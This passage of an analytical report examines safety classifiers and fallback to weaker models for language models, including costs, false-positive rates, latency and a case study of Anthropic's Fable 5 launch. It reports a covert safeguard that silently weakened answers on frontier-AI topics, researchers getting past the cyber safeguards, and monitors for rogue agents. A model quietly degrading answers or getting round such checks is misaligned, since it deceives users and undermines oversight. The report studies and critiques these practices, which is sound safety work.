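A fallback also makes false positives less serious. Under the earlier rule, a system should stop an answer when the probability of harm exceeds C / (C + H), where C is how bad it is to stop a safe answer and H is how bad it is to let a harmful one continue. If the user gets a slightly worse answer instead of none, C might fall from 1 to 0.1. With H at 99, that lowers the threshold from 1% to about 0.1%. H also changes, because it now counts only the harm the stronger model's answer would add beyond the fallback's.

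Operators with a good fallback can therefore justify flagging many more harmless requests. However, they risk underestimating C. The weaker model may work just as well for someone who wants a recipe, but a biologist paying for the stronger model may lose most of its value.

### How a fallback works

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback to a weaker model is on by default. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. If users turn fallback off, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

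API customers have to enable fallback, which switches to a second model only when a classifier refuses a request. They can let Anthropic choose the second model for each category or list up to three models themselves. If the second model is overloaded, the customer receives the original refusal, so a developer who expects many flags needs enough capacity on both models.

What happens next depends on when the block comes and whether the application streams:

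- If the block comes before any output, the second model answers from the beginning. The user only waits longer for the first word.
- If it comes partway through a stream, the text already sent remains, and the second model continues from there. A marker in the data shows where one model stopped and the other began.
- If it comes partway through an answer that the application isn't streaming, the API removes the unfinished text and the second model starts afresh.

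During streaming, a fallback therefore keeps text that Anthropic tells developers to discard after an ordinary refusal. If harm began at token 200 and the guard flagged it at token 250, the user keeps up to 50 harmful tokens. The second model must also continue from those tokens, like a generator that restarts after a bad opening.

On the next turn, the developer's program sends the conversation back to the API. It must keep the visible text and leave the marker in place, but drop the first model's hidden reasoning and its requests for tools that run on the developer's side. If the program includes hidden reasoning from both models and omits or moves the marker, the API rejects the request.

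Moving a long conversation to another model also costs money because each model has its own KV cache. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists cache reads at a tenth of the normal input price and cache writes at 1.25 times that price. If both models had the same base price, writing the conversation to the second model's cache would cost 12.5 times as much as reading it from the first's. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that removes this difference. Developers who write their own retry code have to claim the refund within five minutes, and the retry has to match the refused request almost exactly.

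A single flag can affect many answers. For about an hour after an API fallback, requests in the same conversation go directly to the second model if fallback is enabled. In the apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the guard wrongly flags the fifth turn of a 20-turn conversation and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model writes 16 of the 20 answers. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing that request before switching back.

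When an agent's tool calls another model, the fallback setting doesn't carry over, so the developer has to configure it separately for that call. One turn can also produce several refusals, because the agent and each of its helpers may get one.

Researchers who test models also have to record which model answered, because with fallback on, a test score describes a combination of models. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets testers specify fallback models and reports a refusal if all of them decline.

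### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, but offered Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected partners.

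In its launch post, Anthropic argued that the same request can help a defender or an attacker, and that the model's skills would attract people with strong reasons to get around the safeguards. It therefore made the classifiers broad, and most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, even harmless ones. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the whole release, and it called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is plausible, but the post offers no user study to support it.

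In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but that average is a poor guide to what people in the affected fields experience. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a fallback. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

If the other attempts were unaffected, those that fell back to Opus 4.8 scored about 18 points lower than they would have with Mythos 5. This is much more than the 5.3-point gap between the two models on the whole test. Opus may be especially weak on the tasks that trigger the classifiers, or switching models midway may itself lower scores. Some of the difference could also be chance, since each model made only 445 attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

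The cyber safeguard is a cascade that starts with a probe, like Anthropic's production-grade system. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build working attacks on known browser flaws, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. So in long tasks, the stronger model may do a lot of work before the switch.

### The safeguard that users could not see

The original system card also described a fourth safeguard, which worked differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage. If a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable 5 would answer it, but less effectively, and the user would get no notice. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

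- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- adding "steering vectors" to the model's activations, which push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- making small trained changes to the model's weights, similar to the adapters used for rewriting

The safeguard's targets included the design of AI chips and systems for training large models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as others did, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of the answers they received. The real share could be much lower, because companies that train large models are probably heavy users.

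Anthropic was worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break them would benefit most if the rule went unenforced.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports two main objections in the immediate reaction, one of them to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

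The other objection was to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power without stopping progress. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the restriction would slow AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Critics also worried about academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

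Within about two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, so it could release one quickly with very few false positives.

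The weak results described earlier for self-assessment as a real-time block support this reasoning, because attackers could learn from each block. If the safeguard is hidden, they have to infer whether it is active from the quality of the answers.

But people could probe the cyber and biology safeguards too, and Anthropic had made those visible from the start. The explanation also leaves out how an invisible mistake harms an honest user. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov argues that people can work around a false positive only if they can see it, and notes that code for training a small model often looks like code for training a frontier model. A student who received deliberately weakened advice might spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, or conclude that a good method doesn't work.

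If the safeguard acted on 0.03% of traffic, it could have wrongly weakened at most 300 answers per million. The rate doesn't show how many of those 300 would have been mistakes, and the people affected could not have reported the mistakes.

Self-assessment also flags conversations without telling the user, but it doesn't change the answer, so the user can still trust that the answer is Claude's real attempt. The first version of the Fable 5 safeguard took that assurance away from everyone who asked about training models, including people it never flagged.

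Anthropic made the safeguard visible but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category, which the API now reports as "frontier_llm".

### Changes after June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the cyber safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

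Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The fallback therefore adds little direct protection against this technique.

Anthropic justifies blocking such requests anyway by appealing to what it calls a safety margin. The classifier is designed to flag requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. A larger margin makes serious misuse harder but gives more honest users weaker answers.

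In August, Anthropic reduced the margin for biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the improvement should come in everyday questions about health, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report how many such requests the classifier misses.

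Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable models for professional biology research. It offers some life scientists models with more permissive safeguards through a verification programme, which has to check who people are before making exceptions for work that looks dangerous to a classifier.

The weaker model that answers a flagged request now depends on the subject. Requests about biology or frontier-model development go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8.

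In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, the company had released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad, so that users would not have to wait.

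## The strategies compared on one workload

Suppose a service writes a million answers of 500 tokens each, and 0.1% of them are harmful. If a guard stops each of the 1,000 harmful answers after 10% of its length, the generator skips 450 tokens per answer, or 450,000 in total. That is 0.09% of the 500 million tokens it would otherwise write. Even stopping every harmful answer at its first token would save only about 0.1%.

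### Break-even prevalence

The guard runs on every answer but saves tokens only on harmful ones. Let π be the prevalence, s the share of a harmful answer that the generator skips, and g the guard's cost as a share of the cost of generation. The guard repays its cost when π · s is at least g, so the break-even prevalence is

π* = g / s

A generator with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, and a guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. If the guard reads each token once, g is 14.8%. With s at 90%, the guard breaks even when about 16% of answers are harmful. A linear probe needs about 377,000 operations per token by Cunningham and colleagues' count, so it breaks even at about 8 harmful answers per million.

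An operator who runs a separate guard is therefore usually paying for lower exposure, while a probe can repay its compute. The calculation assumes that the guard catches every harmful answer, never stops a safe one, keeps its KV cache and reads only the answer. It also assumes that a refusal costs nothing. Relaxing these assumptions mostly makes the guard look worse:

- **Missed answers.** On a shared set of test items, *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful cases. A 4-billion-parameter guard with that miss rate would break even at 25%.
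- **Prompts.** If the guard also reads a 2,000-token prompt, the break-even prevalence rises to 82%. With the 19,323-token prompts in Anthropic's 2025 sample, the guard could not break even if every answer were harmful. For a probe that scores the 2,000-token prompt, the figure rises from 8 to 39 per million.
- **Prices.** An operation costs more when a model writes than when it reads. At the Claude 3.5 prices used earlier, reading an answer with Haiku costs 5.3% as much as writing it with Sonnet. The guard then breaks even at about 6%.

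Operation counts also understate how much overhead probes add in practice. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives a serving overhead of less than 0.5%. An overhead of 0.5% would put the break-even prevalence at 0.56%, about 700 times the figure from the operation count. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a probe has to keep its overhead below 0.09% to break even. Larger probes need more compute even by operation count. The guard that Wei and colleagues attach to 8-billion-parameter models has 15.6 million parameters, so by the usual estimate it needs at least 0.2% of the generator's compute.

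### Safe answers that the guard stops

A false-positive rate of 0.05% would stop about 500 safe answers in the million, and a rate of 7.41% would stop about 74,000. The effect on the total number of tokens written depends on what replaces each stopped answer. The next table compares that total with the total without a guard, assuming that the guard stops harmful answers at token 50 and safe ones, on average, at token 250.

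| Each stopped answer gets | 500 safe answers stopped | 74,000 safe answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed refusal, no tokens | 575,000 fewer | 18.95 million fewer |
| A written refusal of 50 tokens | 500,000 fewer | 15.2 million fewer |
| A new answer of 500 tokens | 175,000 more | 18.55 million more |

In the first two rows, the guard seems to save more the more often it is wrong, because the generator never finishes the safe answers it interrupts. These are not real savings, since the users still need an answer. A fairer calculation assumes that harmful requests get a short refusal and that everyone else eventually gets a complete answer. The break-even prevalence is then

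π* = (g + f · d) / (s − ρ + f · d)

where f is the false-positive rate, d the share of a safe answer that the system discards, and ρ the length of the refusal as a share of a normal answer. With d at 50% and ρ at 10%, a false-positive rate of 0.05% raises the probe's break-even prevalence from 8 to about 320 per million. The tokens lost to false positives outweigh the probe's own operations by about 36 to 1. At a rate of 7.41%, the probe would break even only if 4.4% of answers were harmful.

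### Why test results do not predict ordinary traffic

The 7.41% that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SentGuard* is an average over five safety benchmarks. Their guard's false-positive rate ranged from 4.49% on WildGuardTest to 15.20% on Safe-RLHF. Llama Guard 3's rate varied far more in the same test, from 9.86% on BeaverTails to 59.41% on StreamSafe. A false-positive rate evidently depends on the safe answers as much as on the guard, and benchmark designers choose safe answers that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Ordinary requests, such as those for help with a spreadsheet, give the guard far fewer chances to make a mistake.

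Even test sets built from real conversations can misrepresent production traffic. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its models did not yet handle well, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *WildChat* (2024) reports more toxic content in its public chat logs than in the other datasets it examined. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and it refused only 0.038% of production traffic.

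The 0.05% comes from production, but it is a flag rate. If r is the share of harmful answers that the guard catches,

flag rate = r · π + f · (1 − π)

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million. Some of those flags may be correct, so 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate in Anthropic's traffic, where requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer than 0.1%. In the example workload, a guard that caught all 1,000 harmful answers would have a flag rate of at least 0.1%. Using 0.05% as the false-positive rate for this workload assumes that the guard wrongly flags harmless answers as often here as in Anthropic's traffic.

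An operator can also change the flag rate even if users' requests stay the same, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier.

The subject of the questions matters just as much. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On another test suite, counting its refusals as failures lowered its overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but drastically lowered its scores in the affected subjects.

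### Published figures for prevalence

Published figures come close to measuring the prevalence of harmful answers, but they count sensitive messages, most of which presumably received an acceptable reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so together they cover at most 0.09% of messages.

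*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) reports a much higher figure, with OpenAI's moderation tool flagging at least one message in 5% of conversations. This is again a flag rate, and it counts whole conversations, including users' messages. The researchers believed the tool missed a lot of harmful content, so the true share could be higher. But 5% is still less than a third of the rate at which the separate guard breaks even.

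The next table varies the prevalence and assumes that the guard catches every harmful answer.

| Prevalence | Generated tokens saved | Correct flags at a 0.05% false-positive rate | Correct flags at 7.41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 67% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 95% | 12% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 99% | 42% |
| 20% | 18% | 99.8% | 77% |

A guard can look reliable in a test but produce mostly false alarms in use. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour. One of them, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In the test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, which *StepShield* calls a realistic rate, and about 60% of the monitor's alerts were correct. If only 0.1% of runs were rogue, 1.7% of its alerts would be correct.

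### How long a check takes

To estimate delay, we need to know how long each check takes, and published times differ widely even for related guards. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3 at more than 57 ms on an NVIDIA H100, a figure taken from an earlier paper. In *BabelSafe* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version took 91 to 147 ms, depending on the dataset. Kuamr and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for a Llama Guard model on harmless prompts and 0.96 seconds on attacks. Hardware, software and input length probably explain most of the difference.

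The length of a guard's verdict can affect its speed more than the guard's size does. In the BabelSafe test, Qwen3Guard-Gen took about 0.2 seconds with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.3 seconds with 4 billion. Both versions were slower than the larger Llama Guard 3, probably because they write longer verdicts. Guards that reason before answering are slower still. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds per prompt for a guard with reasoning and 0.067 seconds for a comparable guard without it. Pal and colleagues keep their guard fast by having it write a single token, "allow" or "block".

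None of these tests is fully independent, because each team was also presenting its own guard. Most of the tests timed single judgments of complete texts, so they do not show how well a guard keeps up with a live stream.

These differences hardly matter for a system that holds the whole answer. At 80 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 6.25 seconds to write, and the check adds between a tenth and two thirds of a second in most of these tests. The differences can be decisive for sentence checks. A ten-token chunk takes 125 ms to write, so a 100 ms check finishes before the next chunk is ready. A 300 ms check would add 175 ms of delay on almost every chunk, and the 50 checks would delay the end of the answer by 8.9 seconds.

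### All the strategies in one table

The next table applies each strategy to the million answers. The generator has 27 billion parameters and writes 80 tokens per second. Separate guards and the rewriter each have 4 billion parameters and keep their caches. In harmful answers, the harm begins at token 41. Every design flags all 1,000 harmful answers and 500 safe ones. Designs that check during generation flag the harmful answers at token 50 and the safe ones at token 250. Real probes, guards and cascades have different error rates, but using equal rates makes it easier to see the effect of the design itself.

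"Extra compute" is the compute used for guards and replacement text, as a share of the compute used to generate the answers. It excludes prompts and does not subtract the compute saved on text the generator skips. "Discarded tokens" include text that the user saw before the system withdrew the answer. M marks measured figures, and all others are calculated.

| Strategy | Extra compute | Added wait for the first word | Harmful tokens seen per harmful answer | Discarded tokens, total |
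|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full buffering | 14.8% | 6.35 s | 0 | 750,000 |
| Sentence checks | 14.8% | 0.16 s, including a 0.036 s check (M) | 0, or 10 for each harmful chunk missed | 175,000 |
| Probe without a buffer | 0.0007% of operations; under 0.5% serving overhead (M) | 0 | 10 | 175,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 0.8%, with 5.5% escalated (M) | 0, but 5.5% of answers pause for 0.1 s | 10 | 175,000 |
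| Full buffering, then rewriting | 14.9% | 6.35 s, or 12.7 s if flagged | 0, unless harm survives the rewrite | 750,000 |
| Sentence checks, then regeneration | 14.8% | 0.29 s; a flag adds a 0.57 s pause | 0, if the buffer contains all the harm | 60,000 |
| Cascade, then fallback | 0.9% | As for the cascade | 10, which stay on the screen | 0 when streaming |

The regeneration row assumes a 20-token buffer and retries that succeed half the time. In the fallback row, the second model continues from the partial answer, following the rule for streams in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). Without streaming, the system would discard 175,000 tokens.

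The added compute depends almost entirely on what runs on all traffic. A separate guard on every answer adds about 15%, whatever happens after a flag, while designs that start with a probe add less than 1%. Rewriting adds less than 0.1 percentage points because the guard flags only 1,500 answers. Delay depends mainly on how much text the system holds back. Adding a ten-token buffer to the probe would remove the exposure in this example and delay the first word by an eighth of a second. A buffer would do the same for the cascade if the stream paused before releasing the flagged text.

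These results change if the guard makes more mistakes or its software is less efficient. At a 7.41% false-positive rate, rewriting would add 3.3 percentage points, and full buffering would discard 37.5 million tokens, or 7.5% of the generator's output. Without a cache, sentence checks would process 12,750 tokens per answer, and the guard would use almost four times as much compute as the generator.

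The measured entries also come from different systems. The 5.5% escalation rate comes from Anthropic's weapons classifiers on Anthropic's traffic, and the 36 ms check comes from a research prototype. No study has run all these strategies on the same traffic, so small differences between rows are weak evidence that one strategy is better than another.

### Longer answers and agent runs

Beyond about 500 tokens, longer answers barely lower the break-even prevalence, the share of answers that must be harmful for a separate guard to save as much compute as it uses. SentGuard stops a harmful answer after about 20 tokens, so the generator skips 60% of a 50-token answer, 96% of a 500-token one and 99.6% of a 5,000-token one. The corresponding break-even prevalences are 25%, 15.4% and 14.9%. Because the skipped share, s, cannot exceed 100%, the break-even prevalence cannot fall below g, the guard's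 compute as a share of the generator's, which is 14.8%.

Length has a much larger effect on delay. Holding a 5,000-token answer keeps the user waiting for more than a minute. A sentence check or a small buffer delays the first word no more than before. A guard that rereads the answer at every ten-token chunk would use about 37 times as much compute as the generator.

The extreme case is an agent that works for hours. Suppose it writes 100,000 tokens in 200 steps of 500 tokens, and the guard wrongly flags 0.05% of safe steps. If the errors are independent, 9.5% of safe runs will contain at least one false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags 7.41% of safe steps, practically every safe run will contain one. Real errors cluster because one security-related file can affect many steps. Fewer runs would therefore be interrupted, but some would be interrupted repeatedly.

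If one of 1,000 such runs is harmful, stopping it after 10% saves 90,000 tokens. At the lower error rate, the guard also interrupts about 95 safe runs. If each interruption ends the run, on average about halfway through, the system discards roughly 4.75 million tokens, more than 50 times what it saved. For single answers at the same error rate, the guard saved 450,000 tokens and wasted 125,000.

The system can avoid most of this loss by repeating or handing over only the flagged step. If it discards half a step at each of the 95 false alarms, it wastes about 24,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where only the sub-agent that receives a refusal moves to the weaker model and the others continue as before.

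The guard also needs a cache that lasts for the whole run. If it rereads all earlier steps after each new one, it processes about 10 million tokens, using 15 times as much compute as the generator uses to write the 100,000 tokens. Holding the whole run before checking it would mean waiting almost 21 minutes for the text alone. An agent can't work this way if it has to act on each step before it can write the next.
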